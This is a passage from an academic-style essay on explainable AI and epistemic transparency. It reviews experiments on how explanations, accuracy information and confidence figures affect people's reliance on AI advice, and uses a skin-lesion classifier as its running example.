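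*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) measured reliance instead. In this experiment, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a computer. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation of which features had mattered did not increase that influence. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness also did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions. A hospital that asks its doctors which explanations they like may therefore learn very little about what changes their decisions.

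### The earlier debate

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its estimates. People who saw a simple formula were better at predicting what the model would estimate, but no better at following its estimates when that would have helped them. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake by the model, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The formula was a perfectly faithful explanation because it was the model itself, so faithfulness evidently isn't enough to help people find errors.

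Also in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied tasks at which people and AI were about equally good, so the two together had room to do better than either alone. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) summarise the results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Explanations didn't make the teams more accurate than the AI's predictions alone. They increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions, even when people had written the explanations. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without it.

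Schemmer and colleagues got a more favourable result in 2023. They asked 199 crowd workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with AI advice. About half of the participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI, according to LIME. The explanations raised the rate at which people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice from 30% to 39%. The rate at which they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice changed little, from 72% to 69%.

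Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations did more than make people accept AI advice more often, because a general increase in acceptance would also have made people give up right answers. But their data are compatible with people keeping those answers about ten percentage points less often, which would be as large as the rise in switching. Final accuracy was 53.9% without explanations and 56.3% with them, a difference that was not significant. Average reported trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so explanations changed people's behavior without raising their reported trust.

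In their study, someone who always followed the AI's advice would have scored only 50% on the reviews the researchers had selected, slightly less than the participants did. The study is therefore a poor example of people ignoring an AI system much more accurate than themselves, which is how Buijsman (2026) cites it.

Information about an AI's accuracy may be more useful to people than highlighted words. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's earlier experiment on hotel reviews to measure how much people gained from the way they relied on the AI. They gained more from being told how accurate the AI was than from seeing heatmaps of highlighted words, probably because an accuracy figure shows how often the AI is right and a heatmap doesn't.

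### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people who accept wrong advice are often making a sensible choice about effort. People given an AI's answer can accept it, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. Checking makes sense only if it is much easier than doing the task. In a reading task that Bansal and colleagues used, working through the explanation took about as much effort as answering the question. In another experiment, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal. The explanation broke the meal into its ingredients, but guessing the calories in each ingredient was no easier than guessing the total.

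To test the idea, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes with four possible exits, because they could control how difficult the mazes were. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. Across five experiments with 731 crowd workers, the researchers mainly measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

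Highlighted routes made no clear difference in small mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, people with highlighted routes accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They were also more accurate, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The researchers had also predicted a benefit in medium-sized mazes but didn't find one.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the route was a written list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong suggestions as with no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue where the route crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw that version, with about three wrong suggestions each. By the earlier calculation for a test with no errors, the true rate of accepting wrong suggestions could still be 6% or more.

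People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations when the maze was harder.

The account amounts to a simple rule. Checking is worth the effort when

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake > effort of checking

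If the advice is wrong one time in five and a correct answer pays 50 cents, even a perfect check is worth at most 10 cents. If a correct answer pays one cent, the check is worth at most a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would trace a route through a large maze for that.

The second term in the rule accounts for several of the disappointing results. A highlighted word in a hotel review takes a second to read but reveals little to people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones. The heatmaps on the chest X-rays were also quick to look at, but they didn't make the bias obvious. By contrast, anyone who compares 213 million with 430 million can see that Brazil doesn't have two thirds of the continent's population.

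The rule doesn't explain why explanations often increase acceptance when people don't check them. People may take an explanation as a sign of competence, as they seem to have done with links to sources. The written directions in the maze experiment had no such effect, perhaps because the researchers had removed features known to affect trust, such as a humanlike name for the AI. So explanations probably have two separate effects. They can help people check the advice and can make it look better supported, and the overall result depends on which effect is stronger.

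Mazes are also a very favourable case, because a valid route proves that an exit is correct. Doctors rarely get such proof. The lesion classifier's overlay doesn't prove that a mole is benign, however long the doctor studies it. A photograph of the same mole taken two years earlier might be more useful, even though it explains nothing about the classifier, because the doctor could see in a few seconds whether the mole had changed.

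### Accuracy and effort

People have less reason to check a system's advice as the system gets more accurate, but an experiment that Buijsman cites suggests they may then check too little. In 2022, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, and they also spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks. The study measured accuracy and effort, and it compared better and worse systems, not systems with and without explanations.

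Experience helped recruiters who used the less accurate system but hurt those who used the more accurate ones, especially the one that was always right. Experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves, which is useful when the advice is often wrong but leads to mistakes when the advice is always right.

The recruiters' behaviour may have been reasonable from their own point of view, even if it produced worse evaluations. Outside an experiment, a recruiter who checks every recommendation does the extra work herself, while a bad hire mostly harms the employer. The same can happen in a hospital, where checking takes up a busy doctor's time, but the errors she misses harm the patient.

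People adjust their reliance only roughly to a system's accuracy, though. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied both the accuracy laypeople were told and the accuracy they observed, then measured reported trust and how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. Buijsman reports that people who believed the model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, compared with 75% for people who believed it was 60% accurate. A 35-point difference in stated accuracy therefore changed agreement by only 6 points, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense.

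Observed accuracy had a somewhat larger effect. After feedback halfway through, people's agreement settled at around 75% for a model they had seen be right 55% of the time, and at 85–90% for one that had always been right. They still agreed far too often with the weaker model. Making a model's stated accuracy easier to understand may not solve this, since He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that understanding a system's accuracy better didn't necessarily improve reliance or team performance.

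### Crowd workers and real work

Most of these experiments used crowd workers, who had little at stake. Kim and colleagues paid $3.75 for a session that typically lasted 15 minutes, and Schemmer and colleagues paid a bonus of 12 cents for each correct answer. The maze experiments show that people check more when they have more to lose from a mistake. Crowd workers may therefore accept wrong advice more readily than a doctor diagnosing cancer. But when the waiting room is full, checking takes the doctor's time away from other patients, so it isn't obvious who would check more.

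In many of these experiments, the AI made mistakes much more often than a product in normal use would, which gives participants more reason to stay alert. People may be less likely to notice an error when the AI is wrong in one case out of 200 than when it is wrong in half of them. If so, the experiments make people look better at catching mistakes than they would be with a more accurate system at work.

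The choice of tasks can also distort results. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. That is probably why people who saw no explanation or sources agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The differences between conditions are therefore a better guide to other settings than the percentages.

The studies of clinicians suggest that the modest effect of explanations isn't simply due to using crowd workers. But clinicians in experiments usually read case descriptions or stored scans, and no patient's treatment depends on their answers. They also have little chance to learn how a particular system fails. The doctor who learned from overlays that hair confuses the lesion classifier needed 200 patients to learn it, and an experiment that lasts 15 or 20 minutes can't detect a benefit like that. A group of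 hospitals could look for it by giving overlays to a randomly chosen half of their dermatologists for a year and comparing how many melanomas each half missed.

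## What is epistemic transparency, and should it be defined by what users need?

The highlighted routes in the maze experiments helped people catch wrong suggestions in the largest mazes but did not show how the AI had chosen an exit. One could call a system that provides such routes transparent, because its users can judge its output, or a black box, because they know nothing about how it works.

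In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif points out that writers use "transparency" and "opacity" sometimes for a computation and sometimes for the model it belongs to. They may also mean either a property of the system or a person's epistemic situation, meaning what she is in a position to know. *Epistemic* transparency describes the person's situation, and the main disagreement is about what she has to know.

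### Knowing every relevant element

In the strict sense, epistemic transparency is the opposite of Humphreys's epistemic opacity, so a person has it only if she knows every element that matters to whether a result is justified. There could be many such elements. In the lecture slides *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, Durán includes a program's variables, function calls, conditional statements, arithmetic and error handling, as well as the practices and metrics involved.

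No doctor could learn all this about a classifier. Durán quotes Humphreys, who concluded in 2004 that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". Durán agrees, and looks outside the algorithm, to computational reliabilism, to justify its output.

Durán also doubts that looking inside a system could justify its output, even if people managed to do it. Apart from the regress of explainers, he sees a circularity, because the same system produces both the output and the evidence for it. He uses Cynthia Rudin's example of a network that classifies a photograph of a husky. A saliency map, a kind of coloured overlay, can support the label "husky", but a very similar map can support the label "transverse flute". Someone with only the two maps would have no reason to prefer one label to the other.

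That is a good objection to saliency maps, but not to all evidence from inside a system. Developers who find that a network recognises wolves by the snow in the background have a reason to doubt its labels. The reason isn't circular, because they know independently that huskies also stand in snow.

The strict sense of transparency is also all or nothing. By that definition, a doctor who knows a classifier's error rates and the kinds of photograph it gets wrong has no more transparency than a passer-by who has never heard of the classifier. The definition therefore doesn't help a hospital decide what to tell its doctors.

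### Partial knowledge of a system

Creel (2022) divides transparency into three forms in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, so that people can look for the one most useful for their task. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, *structural* transparency is knowledge of how programmers implemented it in code, and *run* transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data. Creel offers this as an alternative to treating opaque systems merely as instruments. Even partial transparency can help scientists explain a result, or recognise that it came from the computation and not from the world.

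Trained models add a difficulty, because an engineer can know a network's design and training program thoroughly without knowing what the network has learned. The philosopher Florian Boge therefore distinguishes *how-opacity*, which concerns how training changes a network in response to data, from *what-opacity*, which concerns what the network has learned. Gim uses this distinction in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* to argue that many explanation methods make the computation more visible but do little to reduce what-opacity. For example, LIME may show that "sneeze" raised the score for flu without showing what pattern the network has learned to associate with flu.

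Gim concludes that strong trust based on explanation requires access to the learned structures that produce a model's outputs, and that reliable predictions are not enough. But a doctor who trusts the classifier because of an independent test isn't basing her trust on an explanation, so this conclusion is no reason for her to give it up.

Each kind of knowledge could reveal a different fault in the lesion classifier.

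| What a person knows | A fault that this could reveal |
|---|---|
| The algorithm as a whole (functional transparency) | The classifier has to answer "benign" or "malignant", even for a photograph of a tattoo |
| The code (structural transparency) | A programming error swaps red and blue |
| One run of the program (run transparency) | The hospital's computer shrank this photograph and blurred the border of the mole |
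| How training changed the network (less how-opacity) | Training ended before errors on rare cancers had fallen |
| What the network learned (less what-opacity) | The network responds to rulers in photographs |

The doctor could act on some of this at once by taking a new photograph or removing the ruler. She could not change the training and would probably not understand a report about it, although a developer would find the report very useful.

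### Transparency as understanding

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers should aim to help people understand models rather than look for explanations in the traditional philosophical sense. Such an explanation has to be true, and Páez thinks nobody can give a true explanation of a particular decision by an opaque model. But people often understand things through representations that are partly false. A metro map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, yet passengers can use it because it has the right lines, stations and interchanges.

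A simplified model of a classifier could help people in the same way under three conditions. It must resemble the original closely enough, its users must know where the resemblance ends, and they must be able to understand it with the expertise and time they have. Páez says researchers have entirely neglected the time condition. None of the methods in a large review from 2018 came with a real experiment on how long people needed to understand the simplified model. A doctor with ten minutes for each patient would want to know this.

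Following this idea, some philosophers define a model as transparent to a person if she can understand it sufficiently well. This definition covers several causes of opacity, since someone may be unable to understand a model because a company keeps its code secret, because she lacks technical training, or because the model is too complex even for its developers. It also allows transparency to come in degrees.

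However, a user can understand a model without being able to judge its output. A doctor might understand that the classifier called a patch benign because the border is regular, but to decide whether to believe the label, she also needs to know how often melanomas have regular borders. An earlier photograph of the patch could help her judge the label even if she didn't understand the classifier at all.

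### Openness to assessment

In medical ethics, epistemic transparency can mean something closer to accountability. Funer (2026), in *Verantwortungsvoller Einsatz von KI und Robotik in der Medizin* ("Responsible use of AI and robotics in medicine"), describes it as an effort to disclose decision processes so that people can justify, check and criticise them. Outsiders must be able to assess an AI system's assumptions, limits and uncertainties, but the system doesn't have to be fully explainable in a mathematical sense. Funer wants developers and hospitals to document the training and validation data, publish error rates, state clearly what the system is for, and record cases where the system and its clinical users disagree.

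A hospital can compile the record of disagreements only after it starts using the system. If staff added the biopsy results, doctors could learn where the classifier tends to go wrong in their own clinic, which the company's tests can't show.

Funer also distinguishes explaining a system from justifying its use. Doctors don't always need to understand how a system works, but they do need to know why using it is right. That depends on evidence that it works under real conditions, and on whether it serves the patient's values. For example, a surgeon treating a head or neck tumour needs to know whether a system favours treatments that prolong life or those that preserve the patient's voice and ability to swallow. The developers could tell her this in one sentence, without describing the network.

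### The user-centred argument

No single author gives the whole argument for defining epistemic transparency by what users need. The following reconstruction combines claims from several:

1. A user's trust in an AI system's outputs is warranted only if it varies with whether the outputs are right.
2. A user can make her trust vary in this way only with information that she can understand and check.
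3. Information about a model's internal mechanism seldom meets this condition for the people who use the model.
4. Information about the evidence for an output, the system's scope and error rates, the uncertainty of the output and what would change it can meet this condition.
5. So if epistemic transparency is supposed to support warranted trust, it should mean giving users information that helps them judge outputs, whether or not it describes the inside of the model.

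The idea that warranted trust has to vary comes from Jacovi and Miller, who apply it to a model as a whole. Extending it to single outputs fits the research on appropriate reliance. Páez argues that information has to suit the user's knowledge and interests. The emphasis on checking comes from *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* by Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who want users to be able to scrutinise a system's conclusions and prove them wrong.

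Páez and Funer deny that doctors need a complete account of how a model works. The list of useful information combines Funer's disclosures with proposals by Marchal and colleagues and by Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*. None of these authors is committed to the whole argument. Páez, for instance, thinks that understanding a decision requires some understanding of the model that made it.

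The right information can reduce the number of labels a doctor has to check. Suppose that 400 of the independent assessor's 500 photographs were sharp and 100 were blurred, and that the classifier was wrong on 8 of the sharp ones and 27 of the blurred ones. A doctor who knows only the overall accuracy of 93% has equal reason to doubt every label, and would have to check about 386 at random to catch 27 of the 35 errors. If she knows that the classifier is less reliable on blurred photographs, she can catch 27 errors by checking only the 100 blurred ones. She can see which photographs are blurred without knowing anything about the network.

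### Reasons, counterfactuals and confidence

Dorsch and Moll propose that a system should give its users reasons for an output, counterfactuals and a statement of its confidence. They base this on a review of experiments about explanation methods, perceived trustworthiness and users' accuracy. They call the resulting relationship between user and system an *epistemic quasi-partnership*. Peleška and Krutský (2025) explain in *John Dorsch*, their report of a talk by Dorsch, that an AI system can find relevant information in large amounts of data but can't be a full partner because it lacks ethical judgement and social accountability.

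One of Dorsch's main examples is a system that helps social workers assess possible child abuse. A social worker given only a risk score can do little except accept or ignore it. Under this proposal, she would also learn which facts mattered most, whether one more call about the child would have changed the recommendation, and how confident the system is. If one call would have changed it, she learns that the recommendation was borderline, but not whether the child is in danger. She may then decide to visit the family before doing anything else.

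Peleška and Krutský are sympathetic but see several problems. Nobody has settled which alternative situations are similar enough to be worth mentioning. Developers usually measure accuracy over a whole set of cases, so they often can't give a meaningful confidence figure for a single prediction. Users may rely too much on a system that reports high confidence. Peleška and Krutský would also require explanations to be faithful.

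Páez raises a more basic doubt about counterfactuals. People who change a model's inputs and watch its outputs learn only rough generalisations from a few cases, and genuine counterfactual reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works. This is a fair warning to a social worker who concludes that one call always matters. But if someone has made the change and rerun the system, she knows what the change does in the case she has to decide.

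### Justification instead of explanation

Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and Julian Savulescu argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people affected by a decision need a justification for it more than an explanation of the model. They imagine a system that ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney. It places all 50 white patients, who are over 50 and in poor health, above all 50 black patients, who are 30 or younger and in good health. Tom, a black patient, is 57th. A list of the features that lowered his score wouldn't show him whether the ranking is fair. He needs to see the whole ranking and learn which moral considerations support it, such as how much each patient needs a kidney and how likely the transplant is to succeed.

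Babic and colleagues consider the defence that a random procedure, such as flipping coins, produced the ranking. Tom could answer this without seeing the program. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 of 100 patients come first, and a random procedure would make each equally likely, so it would practically never put all the white patients ahead of all the black ones.

The proposal suits decisions about what people deserve or what an institution may do to them. It is less useful to a doctor who wants to know whether a mole is malignant, because that isn't a moral question. Babic and colleagues themselves say that people can trust a system they don't understand if it is both reliable and justifiable, so users would still need evidence of its reliability.

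### Answers that users can try to refute

Marchal and colleagues at Google write about AI agents that look for, weigh and pass on information with little human input. They think such an agent is trustworthy only if it has demonstrated competence, people can try to prove its conclusions wrong, and it behaves well as a source, for instance by being honest about the limits of its knowledge. Competence includes being able to tell established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, which current models often confuse.

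An agent should be able to supply an audit trail on request so that its conclusions are *falsifiable*. The trail would include the evidence and tools the agent used, how it vetted its sources and how much weight it gave conflicting findings. The agent should also state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. Marchal and colleagues compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper.

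Suppose a chatbot drafts a treatment plan and adds that one dose is safe only if the patient's kidneys work normally. The doctor can look up the patient's last blood test, and if the kidneys are failing, she has a specific reason to reject the dose. The warning is useful even if it played no part in how the model arrived at the dose, because it is a claim about medicine that she can check in a reference book.

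A statement that the model gave more weight to one clinical trial than to another is a claim about the model, and the doctor cannot check whether it is faithful. An audit trail will therefore help users most when it consists of claims about the world.

### Is this just reliabilism?

A reliabilist can reject the argument's first step. If the classifier is reliable for patients like hers, the doctor is justified in believing every label, including the few that turn out to be wrong. Her trust doesn't have to vary from one label to the next.

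This objection succeeds against the premise as it stands. Nobody's trust could follow correctness exactly, since a doctor who could always tell which labels were right wouldn't need the classifier. A more defensible premise is that trust should vary with how likely an output is to be right, given the available evidence. If nobody knows that blurring matters, a doctor can reasonably trust all the labels equally. Once the assessor has found out that it matters, a doctor who still doesn't know will miss errors she could easily have caught.

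Durán challenges those who defend transparency by appealing to contextual information, such as facts about the setting in which an organisation uses a system. This information comes from outside the algorithm. If it justifies an output more than the algorithm's internal logic does, then these defenders have given up the idea that knowing that logic provides the justification. Durán thinks they should admit this and adopt an external theory of justification like his own.

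A defender of the user-centred argument can accept this, because the argument doesn't depend on information from inside the algorithm. The two sides still disagree about who needs the information. For a reliabilist, a certifier can examine a system's record on everyone's behalf. On the user-centred view, part of the record has to reach the person who makes the decision, because she, unlike the certifier, can see that a particular photograph is blurred.

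Durán's own example of face recognition in criminal cases illustrates the point. A forensic expert may rely on a program that has nearly always identified the right suspect, knowing that other evidence, above all DNA, will probably expose a mistake. In a case without DNA, the program may become an independent source of knowledge about who was at the scene. The program's record is the same in both cases, but without DNA evidence the court needs more information about this particular match. For example, a program that compares the curves of people's mouths will probably fail if the suspect was wearing a mask.

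### People who need to look inside

The Ariane 5 rocket began to break up about 37 seconds into its first flight. Durán describes how engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket. A figure for the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the format the software used to store it, which can't hold numbers above 32,767. Nobody could have detected this problem from the software's good record on Ariane 4. Formal verification, a mathematical check of what a program will do, would have revealed it, but only to someone with access to the code.

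A smaller fault can also be easier to find inside a system than in its results. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple program that allocates organs fairly, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system isn't sufficient for trusting it. They are right, since anyone who understood this program would trust it less, but that is also why understanding it would be valuable. Anyone who read the formula would notice the problem immediately, whereas finding it from the results alone might take thousands of cases.

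So auditors and developers often need to know how a system works. Defining transparency by users' needs allows for this, because an auditor is also a user of information and can use the code to judge the system. People who audit a system and people who use it also need each other's kind of information less than it may seem. An auditor of the Ariane software would have had to read the code to find the limit, but the engineers who wanted to reuse the software needed to know only the limit.

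*Critical Engagement* (2025) poses a harder problem because it concerns doctors. It argues that they benefit from understanding how a model arrives at its recommendations. They can improve their practice by considering whether the model's reasons should change their judgement. A dermatologist might learn from a classifier to look at a feature of moles that she used to ignore. A definition of transparency that covers only whether to accept an output omits this benefit. Funer also says that trust in a system for grading tumours depends on whether people can trace which features its recommendations are based on.

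Both are good reasons to tell doctors which features a model uses, provided that the explanation is faithful. They also show that the premise about internal mechanisms is a generalisation about what most users can do with current methods. If Cammarata is right that researchers can already understand most neurons, developers may learn to turn what they find into warnings that a doctor can check, such as "this label depends on the ruler". The premise would then be less true, but the standard for deciding what to tell the doctor would stay the same.

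Marchal and colleagues expect that AI agents may come to know more than people do in important areas, and in that case looking at outputs may not be enough for anyone. Evaluators would have to judge how plausible, testable and consistent an agent's reasoning was, instead of comparing its conclusions with known answers. People could still check many of those conclusions by experiment, but where they couldn't, they would have a much stronger reason to want to understand the mechanism that produced them.

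### Who checks the disclosures?

*Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, criticises the assumption that people who can see a system will know how it works and be able to govern it. Information designed for users can have a similar limitation, since a doctor can read an error rate without knowing whether the company measured it fairly.

Official approval may not be good evidence for doctors that a medical AI system benefits patients. Funer notes that these systems need a CE mark in Europe, and that the assessment behind it generally requires proof of technical safety and performance, but not a randomised trial showing that patients benefit.

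Marchal and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could carry a digital credential identifying its developer, version and main training data, and that cryptographic signatures could show who produced each piece of information. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine their records and decide between them. A signature can prove that an error rate came unaltered from the company, but not that it is correct. Users would also need some reason to trust the third agent. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records of who produced what could help governments or companies to watch people.

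Still, disclosures differ in how easily users can check them. The doctor can test a claim about blurring by taking a sharper photograph, and can compare a published error rate with her own experience. If the classifier's true error rate for her patients were 7%, the chance of ten or more errors among 60 randomly chosen patients would be below 1%, so ten errors would be good evidence that the true rate was higher. She can't check how the developers collected their training data, and has to rely on an assessor who can. The argument should therefore allow users to check information through an assessor independent of the developer. This brings its conclusion closer to reliabilism, and leaves users without transparency where no such assessor exists.

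### Satisfied users and informed users

If "what users need" meant whatever makes them comfortable, companies could meet the standard with placebo explanations like those in the meal app. Justifications carry the same risk. Babic and colleagues mention the cynical view that a justification is "a sort of opiate for the masses" that placates people and suppresses criticism. They reject this as a reason for giving justifications, but an institution could still use them for that purpose.

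For this reason, we should define the need by what the information lets users do. Information about an output meets a user's need if it makes her better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers can test this with the switching and resistance rates, without asking users whether they liked the explanation. An attractive overlay would fail the test if it made doctors accept more labels, both right and wrong, while a dull note saying that the classifier is often wrong about blurred photographs might pass.

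Passing the test doesn't mean that users will agree. Páez points out that trust also depends on people's goals, resources and willingness to take risks, so one well-informed doctor may order a biopsy where another would wait a month. The test also requires a right answer, which Tom's place in the kidney queue doesn't have. For him, a better test is whether the information would help him find and challenge a bad reason for his place.

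## What would give users epistemic transparency in practice?

The lesion classifier's audiences make different decisions, so a fact that settles the matter for one may be useless to another. A hospital buyer decides whether to use the classifier at all, a doctor decides what to do about one mole, the patient decides whether to accept the doctor's proposal, and an auditor decides whether the whole arrangement works.

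### Four people and one classifier

Someone buying a skin cancer classifier for a hospital wants to know how many cancers it misses among patients like the hospital's, how many false alarms it raises, and which uses the company advises against. The buyer can check some of this by running the classifier on a few hundred of the hospital's old mole photographs with biopsy results. Doctors mostly biopsy moles that already look suspicious, so the classifier will probably score lower than the company reports, but the buyer could still see whether the score drops sharply for one group of patients.

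The doctor needs to know why this particular label might be wrong, for example because the photograph is blurred or because the company tested the classifier on very few moles on the sole of the foot. She can act on either warning within a ten-minute appointment, by retaking the picture or relying on her own examination.

The patient can check almost nothing about the classifier and probably doesn't want to. He needs to know that the doctor used one, what she saw herself, how likely it is that she and the classifier both missed a cancer, and whether he can have a biopsy anyway. He is also better placed than anyone to notice whether the patch changes over the next month, so telling him what to look for lets him check for himself.

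The auditor needs records of individual cases. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* gives the example of a clinician who overrides a high-confidence AI recommendation. For the decision to be reviewed six months later, the hospital would need a record of what she saw on the screen, the confidence score and the model version. A log that records only "approved" or "overruled" can't show whether anyone looked at the case. With the photograph the model assessed and the version number, the auditor can run the case again, and with the eventual diagnosis, the auditor can tell whether the clinician or the model was right.

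### What users and builders ask for

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) studied transparency in generative AI. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the researchers surveyed 250 users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. They also held a focus group with about 20 of the users. Survey respondents rated the importance of 13 features, including source citations, confidence indicators, privacy information and independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they used had each one. The researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available.

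The average gap was about 35 points for users, 22 or 23 for policymakers and 17 to 19 for builders. Only 28% of users said that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. The largest unmet need was an indication of the system's confidence, with a gap of 55 points among users and about 30 in the other groups.

The gap is an odd measure because it subtracts a percentage of people from a rating. All the groups rated almost everything as important, so the differences between them come almost entirely from what they thought was available. Many people didn't know what was available. For example, 121 of the 400 couldn't say whether anyone had independently audited their tool, and the researchers left such answers out. The survey is better evidence of what people want and can find than of what developers publish. It also can't show that these features would help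 people make better decisions.

It found that builders were more likely than users to care about understanding how a system works, while users cared more about whether the system's outputs were true. What users wanted also depended on the task. When they had to pick the three most useful features, 12% chose a statement of what the system should not be used for if the question was an everyday one, compared with 44% if it was about health.

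People who build AI systems disagree about what transparency is for. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company who had built *multi-agent* systems, in which several language models divide up a task and message each other. Eight had technical jobs, and five had other roles, such as designer or product manager. Some focused on what developers need, such as a log of every message between agents or a view of what information each agent had when it made a choice. Others thought users needed something simpler. One interviewee said that companies list everything a product can do but very rarely what it can't.

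Suppose a hospital's chatbot uses one agent to look up guidelines, another to read the patient's blood tests and a third to draft a treatment plan. If the second agent uses a test from last year, the plan may still look sensible. Although the developer needs the message log to find the fault, the doctor only needs to see the date of the blood test beside the dose.

The "catch-22" in the title came from a participant who thought that businesses would need transparency before they could depend on such systems, but that early customers mostly want proof that the product works and aren't asking for transparency yet. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it is too late for an auditor, who can't recover a log that the system never kept. The study had only 13 participants, all from one company, so it shows the range of opinions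 better than how common each one is. It also reports what builders think users need, and they may be wrong.

### Documentation and error rates

Developers often describe a model in a *model card*, a short document about its training data, intended uses, performance and known faults. A *system card* does the same for a whole product. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 32% of users had heard of model cards and 29% of system cards, compared with roughly three quarters of builders. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven and often missing. They also cite a Stanford index of 100 transparency indicators, on which the developers of large models scored 17 points lower on average in 2025 than in 2024.

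It doesn't matter much that patients don't read model cards, as long as someone does and passes on what matters. The hospital buyer is the natural reader. Suppose the card for the lesion classifier reports that it missed 12 of 240 melanomas on light skin and 3 of 20 on dark skin. With only 20 cases, the true miss rate for dark skin could plausibly be anything from 3% to 38%, so the buyer should ask the company for more data. If the card gave only the percentages, 5% and 15%, she couldn't tell how uncertain the second figure was.

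### What a confidence figure means

A confidence figure gives the doctor information about a single output, which a model card can't do. It is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 95% of the outputs to which the system gives 95% confidence are right.

Suppose that the classifier labels 400 moles benign with 95% confidence, and that follow-up shows which of them really were.

| Patients | Moles labelled benign at 95% | Really benign | Share |
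|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 360 | 350 | 97% |
| Dark skin | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| All | 400 | 380 | 95% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated over all 400 moles, but for a patient with dark skin the figure on the screen should be 75%, and one in four such patients would go home with a cancer. Developers therefore have to check calibration, like accuracy, separately for each group that might differ.

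A confidence figure can be calibrated and still be uninformative. If nine in ten moles at a clinic are benign, a program that ignores the photograph and always outputs "benign, 90%" is calibrated. A good confidence figure also has to be higher for moles that are easy to classify than for hard ones.

In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, showing participants a model's confidence in each prediction helped them follow the model when it was likely to be right, but it didn't make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that improving accuracy also depends on whether the person knows something the model doesn't. If the doctor sees "60%" and has no other way to judge the mole, she knows she should worry but not which way to decide. In a clinic she could order a biopsy, an option such experiments don't usually offer.

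A language model can also output a confidence level in words, and one of the builders in the study by Naik and colleagues had tried prompting models to do so. These statements are model outputs too, so "I'm 90% sure" gives the user very little information about whether an answer is right until someone has compared a few hundred such statements with the correct answers.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

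People can ignore a confidence figure as easily as an explanation, so some researchers have changed when the advice appears. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI system's help. In some versions, participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to ask for it. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these *cognitive forcing* designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

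Participants disliked the designs that worked best, though, and the designs benefited people who like effortful thinking more than those who don't. The designs also take time to use. A dermatologist could reasonably give her own opinion before seeing the AI's on the day's ten doubtful moles, but she would soon resent doing so for the other fifty.

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change in 2023. Most decision aids give a recommendation and then explain it, leaving the user to accept or reject it. In what Miller calls *evaluative AI*, the user names a possibility and the system lists the evidence for and against it, without recommending an answer. A doctor could name melanoma, then a harmless mole, and compare the evidence for and against each.

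One way to measure such evidence is to compare how common a feature is when the hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false. If 60% of melanomas but only 20% of harmless moles have an irregular border, an irregular border triples the odds of melanoma. If 20% of melanomas and 60% of harmless moles have an even colour, an even colour divides the odds by three. Assuming that the features are independent, a mole with both has the same odds of melanoma as before either was considered. A doctor who saw only the verdict "benign" wouldn't know that one feature was evidence for melanoma and the other was evidence against it.

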